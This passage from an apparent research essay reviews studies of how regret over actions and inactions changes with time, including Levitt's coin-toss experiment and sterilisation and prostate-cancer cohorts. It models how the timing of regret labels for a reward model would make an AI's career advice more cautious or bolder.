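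Towers and colleagues conclude that the shift towards inaction is an artefact of counting regrets instead of measuring their intensity. That conclusion is too strong, because their survey includes only regrets that had survived. Suppose 60 people begin with an action regret of intensity 5 and 40 with one of intensity 7, for an average of 5.8. The 60 then repair the damage and no longer name the action as their greatest regret. The average among the remaining 40 is 7, although nobody's regret has grown. If ordinary action regrets fade quickly, those that remain could therefore be fewer but more intense on average, which is what the survey found. Still, the result counts against the claim that the inactions people remember hurt more than the actions they remember.

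Students' regrets about their education show a similar pattern over shorter periods. For *Investigating the content and correlates of undergraduate students' academic regrets* (Ranellucci, 2025), students described their most severe academic regret, said whether it concerned something done or not done, and rated the negative feelings it had caused in recent months on a five-point scale. Among 138 students from various programmes, the two kinds of regret did not differ significantly in intensity. Among 118 students from a computer science course, regrets over inactions were slightly less intense (2.39, against 2.82 for actions). Many students regretted choosing the wrong class, programme or school, so the results are relevant to career advice, but Ranellucci did not compare old regrets with recent ones.

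People can regret one choice more often but another more intensely, so the wording of a regret label determines whether the reward model learns frequency or intensity. A yes-or-no question captures frequency. With a nine-point scale, a few people who bitterly regret having moved can outweigh many who mildly regret having stayed.

### How regret over an action can fade

Gilovich and Medvec (1995), in *The Experience of Regret*, argue that several processes cause the shift. They propose that some weaken regret over actions, while others strengthen regret over inactions or keep it in mind. If this is right, the speed of the shift should vary with the decision, because the processes do not apply equally to every choice.

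People can repair the results of a bad action. Someone who joins the wrong company, for example, can look for another job. Gilovich and Medvec add that acting once makes it easier to act again. A person who has moved has already broken a routine, and her circumstances are still unsettled, while a person who stayed still faces whatever kept her there. They asked people to recall their most regretted action and their most regretted inaction, and 65% had made more significant changes in response to the action. This supports the first step of the argument, that people try harder to repair actions, but it doesn't show that the repairs reduced their regret.

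If people can repair the results of a bad decision, a low regret score after two years is partly good news about the original advice. Suppose the user hates the new company, leaves after eight months and finds a job she likes. She may no longer regret leaving her first employer, because it eventually led her somewhere better. A developer who asked her after six months would record a mistake, while one who asked after two years would record that it was easy to fix. Both facts matter for advising the next person, and averaging the two scores would hide them.

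When people cannot repair an outcome, they can change how they think about it, which psychologists call dissonance reduction. A person who regards herself as sensible but has made a foolish choice holds two conflicting beliefs, and she can ease the discomfort by finding something good in the choice. For example, she may decide that her failed company taught her how to manage people. People have more reason to do this for actions than for inactions, because actions cause more regret at first and people feel responsible for them. Gilovich, Medvec and Chen tested this idea with the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a game show in which a player may keep or switch an initial choice. They found that people reduced dissonance more when a bad outcome followed from an action than when it followed from an inaction.

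People can also find something good in a regretted action more easily than in a regretted inaction. A bad job is a definite event with many features, some of which may have been good. Regretted inactions are often spread over years, as when someone never got round to looking for better work, so there is no single episode in which to find something good.

These processes may fail when the outcome is wholly bad. Feeney, McNair and Andelic (2025), in *Debt-related regret and well-being in people resolving problem debts*, point out that someone in severe debt may find little that offsets the loss. They surveyed 260 people resolving such debts, most through a formal repayment arrangement. Fewer than half of the regrets respondents described were about spending or financial decisions. Even among those who said such decisions played an important role in their debts, a substantial minority reported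 no regret over spending. Many regretted waiting so long to seek advice, although people who had waited longer reported better well-being.

Feeney and colleagues suggest that regret over the original spending may fade even when the spending has severe consequences. They surveyed people only once, so they cannot tell whether regret had faded or was always this low. But if they are right, a low regret score would not guarantee that the decision did little harm.

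### Why regret over an inaction can last or grow

People often fail to act because they are afraid, and the fear weakens once the chance has gone. To test this, Gilovich, Kerr and Medvec asked Cornell students and alumni how much adding a demanding course would have affected their grades, sleep and social life. Students asked about the current semester estimated the most disruption, and those asked about the previous semester estimated less. Alumni, who had left an average of three and a half years earlier, estimated the least. Once people no longer feel the fear that held them back, they have trouble explaining why they didn't act, and they may blame their own timidity.

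The study compared different groups and measured confidence, not regret. It also doesn't show which group was right. The alumni may have forgotten how tired they were, or they may have learned since then that they could cope with more than they had thought. The same doubt applies to a user who stayed in her job because a new one frightened her. If she says ten years later that she would have managed perfectly well, her judgment may have become either less accurate or more accurate since the decision.

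Gilovich and Medvec also argue that reasons for acting are easier to recover than reasons for not acting. Their evidence comes from experiments on other topics. When people had to reverse the result of a card game, they usually strengthened the losing hand instead of weakening the winning one. When they explained a contest, they gave more weight to the winner's strength than to the loser's weakness. They also expected extra studying to raise an exam result more than an equal cut in studying would lower it. In all three cases, people paid more attention to what makes something happen than to what prevents it. Someone who left her job can therefore say years later what attracted her to the new one, which makes even a bad move understandable, while someone who stayed may remember the attraction but not the mortgage payments that ruled out leaving.

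This difference should increase with time, because people can remember what they were thinking soon after a decision but later have to infer it. An AI developer could reduce the problem by recording the user's reasons when she decides and showing them to her at the follow-up, much as the BITE tool showed people the original conversation again. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would reduce late regret over inactions.

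The consequences of an inaction are also open-ended. A person who took a bad job knows roughly how it turned out, but a person who refused a job can keep thinking of more good things it would have led to, such as a promotion, a move abroad or a friendship. Gilovich and Medvec make this argument but cite no experiment that measured whether people think of more such benefits as time passes.

More recent work supports the weaker point that regret depends on which alternatives come to mind. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues drew people's attention to some of the available options and found that this raised regret over both actions and inactions. Regret was weaker when more options were highlighted. A follow-up message that reminds a user of one job she turned down might therefore create some of the regret it is meant to measure.

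The last proposed process concerns memory. Psychologists have suggested since the 1920s that people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones, a tendency called the Zeigarnik effect after Bluma Zeigarnik. Many regretted inactions are unfinished. Someone who regrets never learning French can still start, whereas someone who regrets joining the wrong company cannot undo having joined. People may therefore think of their inactions more often, even if each thought is no more painful.

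The direct evidence here points the other way. In Ranellucci's first group, students who regretted an inaction reported slightly fewer intrusive thoughts about it than students who regretted an action (1.72 against 2.04 on a five-point scale), and the second group showed no difference. Intrusive thoughts are unwanted and distressing, though, so the scale might miss someone who occasionally wonders about something they didn't do.

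Researchers also disagree on whether an open opportunity makes regret last, as Papé and Martinez (2017) describe in *Past and future regret and missed opportunities*. Roese and Summerville hold that regret lasts while people can still correct something, because it pushes them to act, and that people make peace with what they can't change. Beike, Markman and Karadogan hold that an open opportunity gives people hope, so they regret lost opportunities most. A third account, by Summerville, combines these by proposing that people at first regret what they can't correct more than what they can, and that this later reverses. For a user who declined a job, the first and third accounts predict more lasting regret if similar jobs are still available, and the second predicts more if the chance will never return. A developer could record at the follow-up whether the option was still open, which would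 help to separate these cases.

Some inaction regrets disappear. Gilovich and Medvec give the example of a shopper who stays in a slow supermarket queue while the next one moves faster, a regret too small to think about for long. They also warn that their respondents came from a culture that admires action and self-fulfilment, and that people in cultures that put more emphasis on duty to others may have more lasting regrets over actions. Many of the action regrets they collected involved harm to someone else, which a person may find harder to repair or explain away than a poor career move.

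### Painful or merely wistful?

Even if people's late regrets are mostly about things they didn't do, it also matters how painful those regrets are. Kahneman objected in 1995 that they are mostly wistful. In his view, a retired accountant may sometimes imagine life as a musician, but the thought doesn't trouble him much. Gilovich and Medvec maintained that regret over inaction could remain painful for a long time.

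Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman (1998) then investigated the matter together in *Varieties of regret*, which reports three studies of the emotions that accompany regrets over action and inaction. Actions mainly brought up "hot" emotions such as anger. Inactions brought up wistful feelings such as nostalgia, but also despair, including misery. Some late regrets over inaction are therefore as mild as Kahneman supposed, and others are as troubling as Gilovich and Medvec had claimed. This finding only partly resolved the disagreement, because it does not show how common each kind is.

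Standard measures of regret can miss this difference. Ranellucci originally included "sentimental" and "nostalgic" in the questionnaire's measure of regret intensity, but dropped both because they were almost unrelated to the other items. Someone whose regret was mainly wistful would therefore score low. This may partly explain why inactions appeared less intense in the second group, although a low score seems right if intensity means distress.

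A question about the choice itself, by contrast, can fail to separate wistful regret from misery. Both the retired accountant and someone who is miserable because she never left a bad employer could agree with the statement "I wish I had made a different choice", which worked well in Marcatto and Ferrante's experiment. A reward model trained on their agreement would treat both responses as equally strong evidence against the advice to stay. A developer who collects labels after several years should therefore ask separately whether the person would choose differently and how much the matter troubles her now. How much weight to give wistful regret is a value judgment, and it affects how strongly late labels would favour bold advice.

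### Different regrets from different periods

This research's main weakness for choosing a follow-up date is that it doesn't follow the same decision over time. The people in Ithaca compared the worst action and inaction of one week with the worst action and inaction of a lifetime. A week's worst regret might be a rude email, while a lifetime's might be a marriage or a career, so the events differ in importance and subject as well as in how long ago they happened. The same problem remains for the museum visitors, although each answered about only one period. Towers and colleagues asked how many years had passed, but a person who regrets something from 1975 and a person who regrets something from 2010 still made different decisions.

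The decision stays the same in the transfer scenario, but the answers are predictions. So none of these studies shows how a user's regret changes between the first week and the tenth year after she takes a job.

Counting regrets also reveals little about which choice leads to regret more often, because people may have far more opportunities to regret one choice than the other. Suppose 100 people receive a job offer, and 20 accept it and 80 decline. Later, 8 of those who accepted and 16 of those who declined regret their choice. The rate of regret is 40% among those who accepted and 20% among those who declined, even though two-thirds of all the regrets concern inaction. A developer who saw only the counts could mistake them for a reason to make the advice bolder. Developers need the rates within each group, which studies that ask people for their biggest regrets cannot provide.

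Nor do the studies say when a crossover would occur, if there is one. Gilovich and Medvec's remark about half-lives can be turned into a simple model. Let regret over an action start at A and halve every h_A years, and let regret over an inaction start at a lower level I and halve every h_I years, where h_I is longer. The two are equal at time

$$t^* = \frac{\log_2(A/I)}{1/h_A - 1/h_I}$$

If action regret starts at 8 and halves every two years, and inaction regret starts at 5 and halves every ten years, they cross after about 1.7 years. If action regret instead takes five years to halve, they cross after about 6.8 years. The model assumes inaction regret never grows; if it did, they would cross sooner. People asked after three years would report more regret over inaction under the first set of numbers, but more over action under the second. Nobody has measured these half-lives for career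 decisions, which would require asking the same people about the same decision more than once.

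## What do people say when one decision is followed for months or years?

Recalled regrets concern different decisions, so researchers can learn how regret changes with time only by asking about the same decision repeatedly. They also need to ask people who chose the other way. Suppose 30% of people who took a new job regret it after two months, and 20% after a year. If regret among people who turned down similar jobs falls from 20% to 5% over the same period, the gap between the two groups grows from 10 percentage points to 15. The later answers would then be stronger evidence against advising people to change jobs, even though fewer of those who changed regret it.

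That comparison can still mislead, because people who leave a job differ from people who stay. They may have better offers or worse bosses. Drawing lots to decide who leaves would solve the problem, and the economist Steven Levitt came close to this by persuading thousands of people to let a coin help them decide.

### A coin toss for people who could not decide

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) describes a website he opened in January 2013 for people struggling with a decision. He recruited them through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, Reddit, and articles in the *Financial Times* and *Forbes*. Visitors picked a question from a menu, such as "Should I quit my job?", or wrote their own. They rated their current happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. They could also name a friend or relative for Levitt to survey, and about 30% did.

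A computer then tossed a virtual coin. For most questions, heads meant making the change within two months, and tails meant keeping things as they were for at least two months. The site produced 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, 2,186 of them about quitting a job. Levitt used ratings by people outside the experiment to class ten of the questions as important, including those about jobs, break-ups and having a child.

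He emailed surveys two and six months after the toss. They reminded people of their question but not of how the coin had landed.

Many people followed the coin toss. At two months, 63% of all actions matched it, where 50% would mean it had no influence. For important decisions, the figure was 56% at both two and six months. People were slow to make changes. At two months, only half of those whose toss came up for change had made it, while 75% of those whose toss came up against change had kept things as they were. By six months, about 60% of each group had followed the toss. Levitt counted time from the toss, not from the change, so someone who resigned in the seventh week had lived with the result for only about two weeks when the first survey arrived.

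### What the coin adds to a simple comparison

People who made an important change were happier than people who did not, by 0.78 points at two months and 1.01 points at six, on a scale from 1 to 10. But they were also younger, less likely to be married and less well paid, and they may have differed in ways Levitt could not observe. The coin gets around this, because the people who got heads and the people who got tails were alike on average before the toss. Levitt's causal estimate divides the difference in happiness between these two groups by the difference in how many of them made the change:

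$$\text{effect of changing} = \frac{\bar{H}_{\text{heads}} - \bar{H}_{\text{tails}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{heads}} - \bar{A}_{\text{tails}}}$$

Here H is average happiness and A is the share of people who made the change. At six months, getting heads had raised that share by 11.2 percentage points for important decisions. Levitt's estimate that changing adds 2.15 points of happiness therefore corresponds to a gap of about 0.24 points in average happiness between people who got heads and people who got tails. The division attributes the whole gap to the roughly one person in nine whose decision the coin altered.

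The estimate applies to people so undecided that a coin toss could sway them, not to everyone who changes jobs. People that undecided may resemble the users who ask an AI whether to take a job offer, since people who have made up their minds have less reason to ask.

The calculation assumes that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. If getting heads also raised happiness by 0.05 points in some other way, such as by giving people hope, the division would magnify that effect and make the estimate about 0.45 points too high.

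The table gives the results for important decisions. The figures in brackets are standard errors, and the true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. For the last three questions, a favourable answer counts as 1, an unfavourable answer as 0 and any other answer as 0.5.

| Question | Asked at | Simple difference between people who changed and people who did not | Effect of changing, estimated from the coin |
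|---|---|---|---|
| How happy are you? | Two months | 0.78 | 0.55 (0.50) |
| How happy are you? | Six months | 1.01 | 2.15 (0.65) |
| How happy would your friends say you are? | Two months | 0.59 | 1.07 (0.49) |
| How happy would your friends say you are? | Six months | 0.72 | 1.42 (0.62) |
| Did you make the correct decision? | Two months | 0.15 | 0.46 (0.09) |
| With perfect foresight, would you decide the same way? | Two months | 0.03 | 0.29 (0.08) |
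| Are you better off than at the time of the toss? | Six months | 0.15 | 0.41 (0.11) |

The questions closest to regret are whether people think they made the correct decision and whether they would make the same one again. After two months, changing had already made people much more likely to answer both favourably, but its effect on how happy they said they were was still unclear. A developer would have found a much stronger reason to recommend change in the answers about the decision than in the happiness ratings. Levitt did not repeat the questions about the decision at six months, so his experiment cannot show whether anything like regret later rose or fell.

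Answers to the different questions were also surprisingly weakly correlated. Across all decisions at two months, Levitt found that happiness had a correlation of 0.18 with thinking the decision correct and 0.10 with willingness to decide the same way, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Answers to the two questions about the decision had a correlation of only 0.28. For less important decisions, such as dieting or getting a tattoo, changing made people more likely to think they had decided correctly but had no clear effect on their happiness at either date.

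### Did the benefit of change grow?

The estimated effect of an important change on happiness rose by 1.60 points between the two surveys, from 0.55 to 2.15. Levitt analysed the surveys separately, but his standard errors allow a rough test. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.495^2 + 0.652^2} \approx 0.82$$

and the 95% range for the increase would run from about zero to 3.2 points. Many people answered both surveys, which probably ties the estimates together and makes the true range somewhat narrower. Taken alone, this is reasonable evidence that the benefit grew.

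The other measure of happiness gives much weaker support. When people guessed how happy their friends would say they were, the estimated effect rose by only 0.35 points, with a standard error of about 0.79. The six-month survey also reached fewer people, so part of any increase could be due to differences in who answered. A growing benefit is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it.

The results for job-quitting are even less certain. The estimated effect on happiness rose from 0.9 points at two months to 5.2 at six, more than half the length of the scale. Getting heads raised the share of people who quit by only seven percentage points, and dividing by that share magnified small differences in happiness about fourteen times. The 95% range at six months runs from about 0.7 to 9.7 points. This supports the view that quitting helped undecided people, but the size of the benefit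 is very uncertain.

Levitt's 2016 working paper splits the results for important decisions by income. At six months, the estimated benefit was 3.1 points for people earning more than $50,000 and 0.6 points for people earning less. Savings may make a risky change easier to cope with, but the difference between these estimates has a standard error of about 1.4 points and could be due to chance.

There will probably be no ten-year survey of the same people. Levitt notes that he could hardly expect reliable answers from them now that the experiment's purpose and results are public.

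### Who answered, and what their friends reported

People completed 13,935 surveys at two months and 8,159 at six. The number fell partly because the experiment ended before 3,655 participants were due to receive the six-month survey. Participants were also unusually likely to be young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Freakonomics who may have wanted to please Levitt by obeying the coin.

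Friends' reports gave some information about participants who did not reply. Among people whose friends described them as happier than average at six months, 82% of those who had made an important change answered the survey themselves, compared with 69% of those who had not. Among less happy people, the figures were 69% and 64%. People whose change had gone well therefore seem to have been especially willing to answer, although the groups were small and the pattern could be due to chance. Levitt estimates that their greater willingness inflated the simple difference in happiness between people who made a change and people who did not by about 10% at two months and 20% at six. A developer who relied on voluntary replies might face the same bias, and it might get worse the longer the developer waited to ask.

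The causal estimates are less vulnerable because they compare heads with tails. They would be distorted only if happy people were more likely to answer after getting heads than after getting tails. Levitt found no sign of this for important decisions, but with only about 100 to 150 people in each group at six months, he could have missed a modest bias.

He also checked whether people exaggerated their happiness to justify a change. Among participants whose friend replied at six months, those who had made a change rated themselves 1.34 points happier than those who had not, and the gap in their friends' ratings was 1.41 points. There is therefore no evidence that people exaggerated only to the researcher, though they may have convinced their friends too. The friends' ratings alone were too imprecise to estimate how much the change itself affected happiness.

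Levitt did not ask the friends whether the decision had been right. Their replies therefore support the participants' answers about happiness, but can't be used to check the answers closest to regret.

### A scale for regret itself

Medical researchers have asked about regret more directly and over much longer periods. Their standard questionnaire is the Decision Regret Scale, which asks patients how much they agree with five statements: the decision was right, they regret the choice, they would choose the same again, the choice did them a lot of harm, and the decision was wise. *Decision regret and long-term weight evolution following laparoscopic sleeve gastrectomy*, a study of weight-loss surgery before kidney transplants, describes the usual scoring. Each answer on a five-point scale is scored 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, with higher scores for more regret, and the patient's overall score is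 the average of the five. Someone who agrees with the favourable statements and disagrees with the unfavourable ones, but never strongly, scores 25.

The total therefore combines a feeling, several judgments of the decision and a report of harm, and a person's answers to these can differ. *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?* reports answers from 136 people who had injections to treat a voice problem. Their average score was 6.6 on the statement about regretting the choice but 15.1 on the statement about making the same choice again. So at least some patients were more reluctant to repeat the choice than regretful about it. A developer who borrows the scale would learn more by keeping the five answers separate.

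Most patients report little regret. *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions* (Becerra Pérez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 59 studies that used the scale and found an average score of 16.5 out of 100, though regret was high for some decisions. Patients tended to regret a decision more if they had felt torn when deciding, their physical health had suffered, or they were anxious.

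### Sterilisation and regret that comes late

A good way to check whether regret over actions fades is to follow people for many years after a deliberate, lasting change. The US Collaborative Review of Sterilization interviewed women repeatedly after operations to close or block their fallopian tubes. *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985) reports that, of 5,022 women in the study, 2.0% regretted the operation after one year and 2.7% after two. Among 3,672 women who had the operation between 1985 and 1987, 7% expressed regret within five years, according to the Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research organisation.

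The longest follow-up is in *Poststerilization regret* (Hillis and colleagues, 1999), which analysed data on 11,232 women. The probability of expressing regret within 14 years was 20.3% for women aged 30 or younger when sterilised and 5.9% for older women.

The five-year and 14-year figures are cumulative. They count every woman who expressed regret at any interview, even if she later changed her mind, so they cannot fall, and their rise does not by itself show that regret became more common over time. Suppose 5 of 100 women regret the operation in the second year, and by the tenth year those 5 no longer regret it but 5 others do. The cumulative figure has doubled to 10%, while the share who currently feel regret is still 5%.

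Much of the regret in the cohort seems to have appeared late. In the 1985 analysis, the two main risk factors were being under 30 and having a caesarean at the same time as the sterilisation. Fewer than 10% of women with both regretted being sterilised. After 14 years, 20.3% of the younger women sterilised after a caesarean had expressed regret at some point. The two groups do not match exactly, but the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that people mostly regret an action early and then get over it. Each woman's regret may still have faded after it appeared. To test that, researchers would need to know the share of women who still felt regret at each interview. To compare action with inaction, they would also need data on women who considered sterilisation and decided against it.

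A woman may regret sterilization long afterward because her circumstances have changed. GLOWM's *Sterilization*, a chapter in an online library of women's medicine, associates regret with events such as a new spouse and the death of a child. Neither would necessarily mean that her original decision was poor, given what she knew. A user who takes a job in a distant city may likewise regret it when a parent falls ill six years later. An AI trained on that user's answer would learn to advise against such moves, but it most needs to learn how often such events happen.

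Younger women have more years ahead in which their lives can change, but the timing of the decision in a woman's life may matter as much as her age. Among women sterilised at 30 or younger, Hillis and colleagues found a cumulative probability of regret of 22.3% if the operation took place within a year of their youngest child's birth, 11.3% if it took place four to seven years afterwards, and 6.3% if they had never given birth. The last figure is about the same as for the older women.

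The apparent size of the age difference also depends on the measure. *Regret following female sterilization at a young age* (2006), a review of 19 articles, found that women sterilised at 30 or younger were about twice as likely as older women to express regret, but 3.5 to 18 times as likely to ask about reversing the operation. Wanting another child does not necessarily mean regretting the operation, since a woman who would like a child with a new partner can still believe that her earlier decision was right. In a 1982 US survey described by GLOWM, 26% of sterilised women wanted more children, but only 10% wanted a reversal.

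### Prostate cancer, treated or watched

Men with localised prostate cancer, which has not spread beyond the prostate, provide a comparison that the sterilisation cohort lacks. Some have surgery or radiotherapy, which can harm urinary, bowel and sexual function. Others choose conservative management, such as active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and treat it only if it progresses. Surveillance is the more cautious choice because it changes less, though it still involves some action.

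Hoffman, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment Decision Regret Among Long-Term Survivors of Localized Prostate Cancer*, surveyed 934 men, 69.3% of the known survivors, about 15 years after diagnosis. Of these men, 14.6% regretted their treatment decision. The figure was 8.2% after conservative management, 15.0% after surgery and 16.6% after radiotherapy. This suggests that even after 15 years, men who chose to act regretted their decision more often than men who chose to wait.

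That evidence has two weaknesses. Harvard Health's *Study investigates treatment regret among prostate cancer survivors* reports that 89% of the men had active treatment, so the 8.2% represents only about eight men out of roughly a hundred. Nobody could ask the men who had died, so if some of them died because they waited, the survivors' answers make waiting look better than it was.

A newer cohort gives a similar result after five years, but only for some patients. Wallis and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Treatment Modality, Functional Outcomes, and Baseline Characteristics With Treatment-Related Regret*, found that more than one man in ten regretted his treatment. According to the medical news site Physician's Weekly, the odds of regret were about 2.4 times as high after surgery as under surveillance (95% range 1.44 to 4.01), while the comparison between radiotherapy and surveillance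 was inconclusive. Among men with high-risk cancer, those who had chosen surveillance or radiotherapy reported more regret than those who had chosen surgery. Results at three years were very similar, so it made little difference whether the men were asked at three years or five.

Another cohort suggests the opposite. In *Long-Term Decision Regret among Patients with Localized Prostate Cancer*, Mali, Katz and colleagues (2025) followed 1,257 men in North Carolina and asked about regret every year. Over five years, 33.3% reported regret, and men under surveillance were 34% more likely to report it than men who had surgery.

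The studies may disagree partly because the researchers counted regret differently. Mali and colleagues would count a man as regretful over the whole period if he worried in the second year about leaving his cancer untreated, even if he felt relieved by the fifth. A single survey in the fifteenth year would miss him. The cohorts may also have differed in how many high-risk men chose surveillance.

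The best way to learn how regret changes over time is to measure current regret at each date. Hurwitz, Cullen and colleagues did this in *Longitudinal regret after treatment for low- and intermediate-risk prostate cancer* (2017), giving the Decision Regret Scale to 652 men 6, 12, 24 and 36 months after treatment. *Decision regret of cancer patients after radiotherapy*, a later German study, summarises their results as showing that the share of men with regret rose over time after radiotherapy and fell under active surveillance. This is the opposite of the shift that Gilovich and Medvec proposed, in which regret over acting declines and regret over holding back grows.

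The reversal makes sense here because harm from radiotherapy can take years to appear, while each year without progression gives a man under surveillance more reason to think he was right to wait. But the result calls for caution, because Medical Xpress' *Decisional regret doesn't differ by treatment in prostate cancer* (2017) reports that overall regret did not differ significantly between treatments. The three-year follow-up was also much shorter than Hoffman and colleagues'.

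Regret over surgery can last for many years. *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors* covers 3,408 German men who had their prostates removed an average of 16.5 years earlier. Of these, 10.9% still regretted the choice. Men with symptoms of depression had more than twice the odds of regret. Low mood may make people judge an old decision more harshly, or lasting regret may lower their mood. A single survey cannot distinguish the two. Either way, a regret label collected after many years partly reflects how the person is doing now.

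### Why average regret can look stable

Reviews disagree on how regret changes with time, but none suggests a large change on average. *Impact and Implications of Regret in Longitudinal Cancer Treatment Decisions*, a dissertation that includes a systematic review of cancer studies, concludes that regret remains stable. *Why do patients regret their prostate cancer treatment*, another systematic review, found more regret among patients whose treatment was longer ago. *Systematic review and meta-analysis on the prevalence and determinants of decision regret* found a marginal association in the same direction among older people with chronic diseases. Many such studies survey each patient only once, so a patient who answers after ten years may have had an older, cruder treatment than one who answers after two.

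Average regret can also stay the same while regret rises in one group and falls in another. Suppose regret rises from 10% to 16% among 100 treated patients and falls from 16% to 10% among 100 patients who waited. The average is 13% on both dates, but waiting is the more regretted choice on the first date and treatment is on the second. A developer who saw only the average might conclude that the follow-up date doesn't matter, when it determines which advice the AI learns to give.

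Delayed side effects are one reason regret can rise. In Mali and colleagues' cohort, men whose bowel symptoms had worsened were 38% more likely to report regret, and those whose urinary obstruction or irritation had worsened were 26% more likely. A career move can also have delayed drawbacks, such as outdated skills or a smaller pension. If these appear only after several years, labels collected after one year will make the move look better than it was.

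The evidence is mixed on whether being able to reverse a decision reduces regret. *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* notes that regret seems less common after a vasectomy, which is easier to reverse than closing the fallopian tubes. But the Guttmacher Institute describes nearly equal regret within five years among sterilised women and women whose husbands had a vasectomy. The wives were judging their husbands' operations, and five years may have been too short for many of them to want a reversal.

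Men with prostate cancer who choose surveillance can still have surgery later, but those who choose surgery cannot reverse it. This may help reduce regret over waiting, because men who become uneasy can act. In many job decisions, staying is also easier to revise, since a user who stays can often look for another job later, while one who resigns may find her old position gone. But when a new job offer won't be repeated, staying is harder to revise.

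Age does not have a consistent effect on regret across medical decisions. Younger women were more likely to regret sterilisation, and Hoffman and colleagues found less regret among men who were older at diagnosis. But *Why do patients regret their prostate cancer treatment* lists older age among the factors associated with more regret. Regret probably depends both on how many years a person has left to live with a decision and on what they can still do about it. A 30-year-old who took the wrong job has more time than an older person to regret it, but also more time to find a better one.

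## How would the date of the question make an AI more cautious or bolder?

Studies of recalled regret suggest that people regret inaction more as time passes, while results from the prostate cancer cohorts are mixed. We can see how either pattern would affect an AI's advice by considering what an AI would recommend if its only goal were to keep regret low.

### A threshold for advising change

A user can either act, for example by taking the new job, or leave things as they are. Let p be the probability that acting would turn out well. If she acts and it turns out badly, her regret when the developer asks at time t is A(t). If she stays and acting would have turned out well, her regret over the missed opportunity is I(t). Otherwise she has chosen the better path, and the model assumes that she regrets nothing. Advice to act then leads to an expected regret of (1 − p)A(t), and advice to stay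 leads to pI(t). Acting gives the lower figure when

$$p > \frac{A(t)}{A(t) + I(t)}$$

The right-hand side is a threshold. An AI that minimises expected regret advises change only if the chance of success is above this threshold, so it becomes more cautious as the threshold rises. The AI can learn this rule without anyone programming it. If a developer fits a reward model to single reports of regret, the model's score for each reply will tend to reflect the average regret that followed similar advice in similar cases, and training will favour advice that led to less regret.

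Suppose that after a week, people rate their regret over a failed move at 6 out of 10 and their regret over a missed opportunity at 3. The AI then advises moving only if the chance of success is above a threshold of 6/9, or 0.67. After ten years, the first rating has fallen to 2 and the second has risen to 4, so the threshold is 2/6, or 0.33. For a user whose move has an even chance of working out, the one-week ratings give an expected regret of 3 for moving and 1.5 for staying, so the AI advises her to stay. The ten-year ratings give 1 for moving and 2 for staying, so it advises her to move.

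The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two regrets, so it would stay the same if both fell by half. Evidence that people feel less regret as the years pass is therefore not enough to tell whether a longer horizon makes an AI bolder. We would also need to know which kind of regret fades faster.

Economists have applied similar reasoning to shoppers. *Dynamic Purchase Decisions Under Regret* models a consumer who can buy a product early or wait, without yet knowing how much it will be worth to her. The more she dislikes regretting a purchase, the more likely she is to wait, and the more she dislikes regretting her hesitation, the more likely she is to buy early. Her choice depends on her own aversions, whereas the caution of an AI trained on regret labels would depend partly on the date the developer picked for asking about regret.

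A bolder AI can give better or worse advice. In the earlier example, staying was worth 8, a successful move 13 and a failed move 3. She could gain or lose 5 by moving, so moving has the higher expected value whenever p is above 0.5. An AI with a threshold of 0.67 would advise against a move with a 60% chance of success, which is worth 9 on average. With a threshold of 0.33, it would recommend a move with a 40% chance, which is worth only 7. If those values include everything she cares about, a longer horizon improves the advice until the threshold reaches 0.5 and makes it worse after that. Minimising regret gives the same advice as maximising expected value only when the ratio of A to I equals the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain.

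### How large might the shift be?

Without measurements of A(t) and I(t) for career decisions, we can roughly estimate the threshold from studies that asked people which of two regrets was worse. If people pick each regret with a probability proportional to its strength, the share who pick the action is A/(A + I), which is also the threshold. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with A and I in place of the exponentials of the two scores.

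On this reading, the threshold from the answers that Gilovich and Medvec collected in Ithaca is 0.53 for the past week and 0.16 for a lifetime. An AI trained on the lifetime answers would recommend a move with a one-in-five chance of success. The threshold from the museum answers that Richardson and Gilovich collected is 0.58 for the last few days and 0.51 for a lifetime. An AI trained on either set of museum answers would advise a user with an even chance of success to stay, and the advice would differ only for users with a chance between 51% and 58%. Given sampling error alone, the true fall in the museum threshold could be anywhere from about 3 to 10 percentage points.

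The share of users affected depends on how their chances are distributed. If chances were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the museum figures would change the advice for 7% of users and the Ithaca figures for 37%. But people with an obviously good or bad option have less reason to ask for advice. If chances were spread evenly between 30% and 70%, the museum figures would change the advice for about 18% of users and the Ithaca figures for about 58%.

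The reading is rough, partly because the share of people who name the action as their bigger regret doesn't measure how much bigger that regret is. If everyone had an action regret of 5.1 and an inaction regret of 5.0, everyone would name the action, and the share would suggest a threshold of 1, while the intensities would give 0.505.

A more serious problem is that each person compared her worst action with her worst inaction, and the stakes of the two could be very different. Someone whose worst action was a bad investment and whose worst inaction was failing to visit a dying parent will name the inaction, but her answer doesn't show whether she would regret staying in a job more than leaving it. People looking back over a lifetime may also have far more missed opportunities to choose from, and the worst of many regrets tends to be worse than the worst of a few.

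The transfer scenario avoids this problem because both students face the same decision. The original answers give a threshold of 0.76 in the short term and 0.36 in the long run, and Yeung's larger replication gives about 0.62 and 0.42. These figures fit the model's assumptions better, but they are based on predictions about strangers.

Intensity ratings suggest instead that a longer horizon would make an AI very slightly more cautious. The average ratings in Towers and colleagues' New Zealand survey imply a threshold of 0.52 about 22 years after the event, compared with about 0.50 from their estimate for a very recent decision. However, the survey included only regrets that had lasted.

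| Evidence | What people judged | Threshold soon after the decision | Threshold long after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilovich and Medvec, Ithaca | Own worst regrets | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Richardson and Gilovich | Own worst regrets | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Gilovich and Medvec, transfer scenario | Regrets of two fictional students | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Yeung, transfer scenario | Regrets of two fictional students | 0.62 | 0.42 |
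| Towers and colleagues | Intensity of own greatest regret | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Most of these figures suggest that a longer horizon would make an AI bolder. The 37-point fall comes from only 32 people, so a fall of between 7 points (the museum data) and 20 points (the replicated scenario) seems more plausible.

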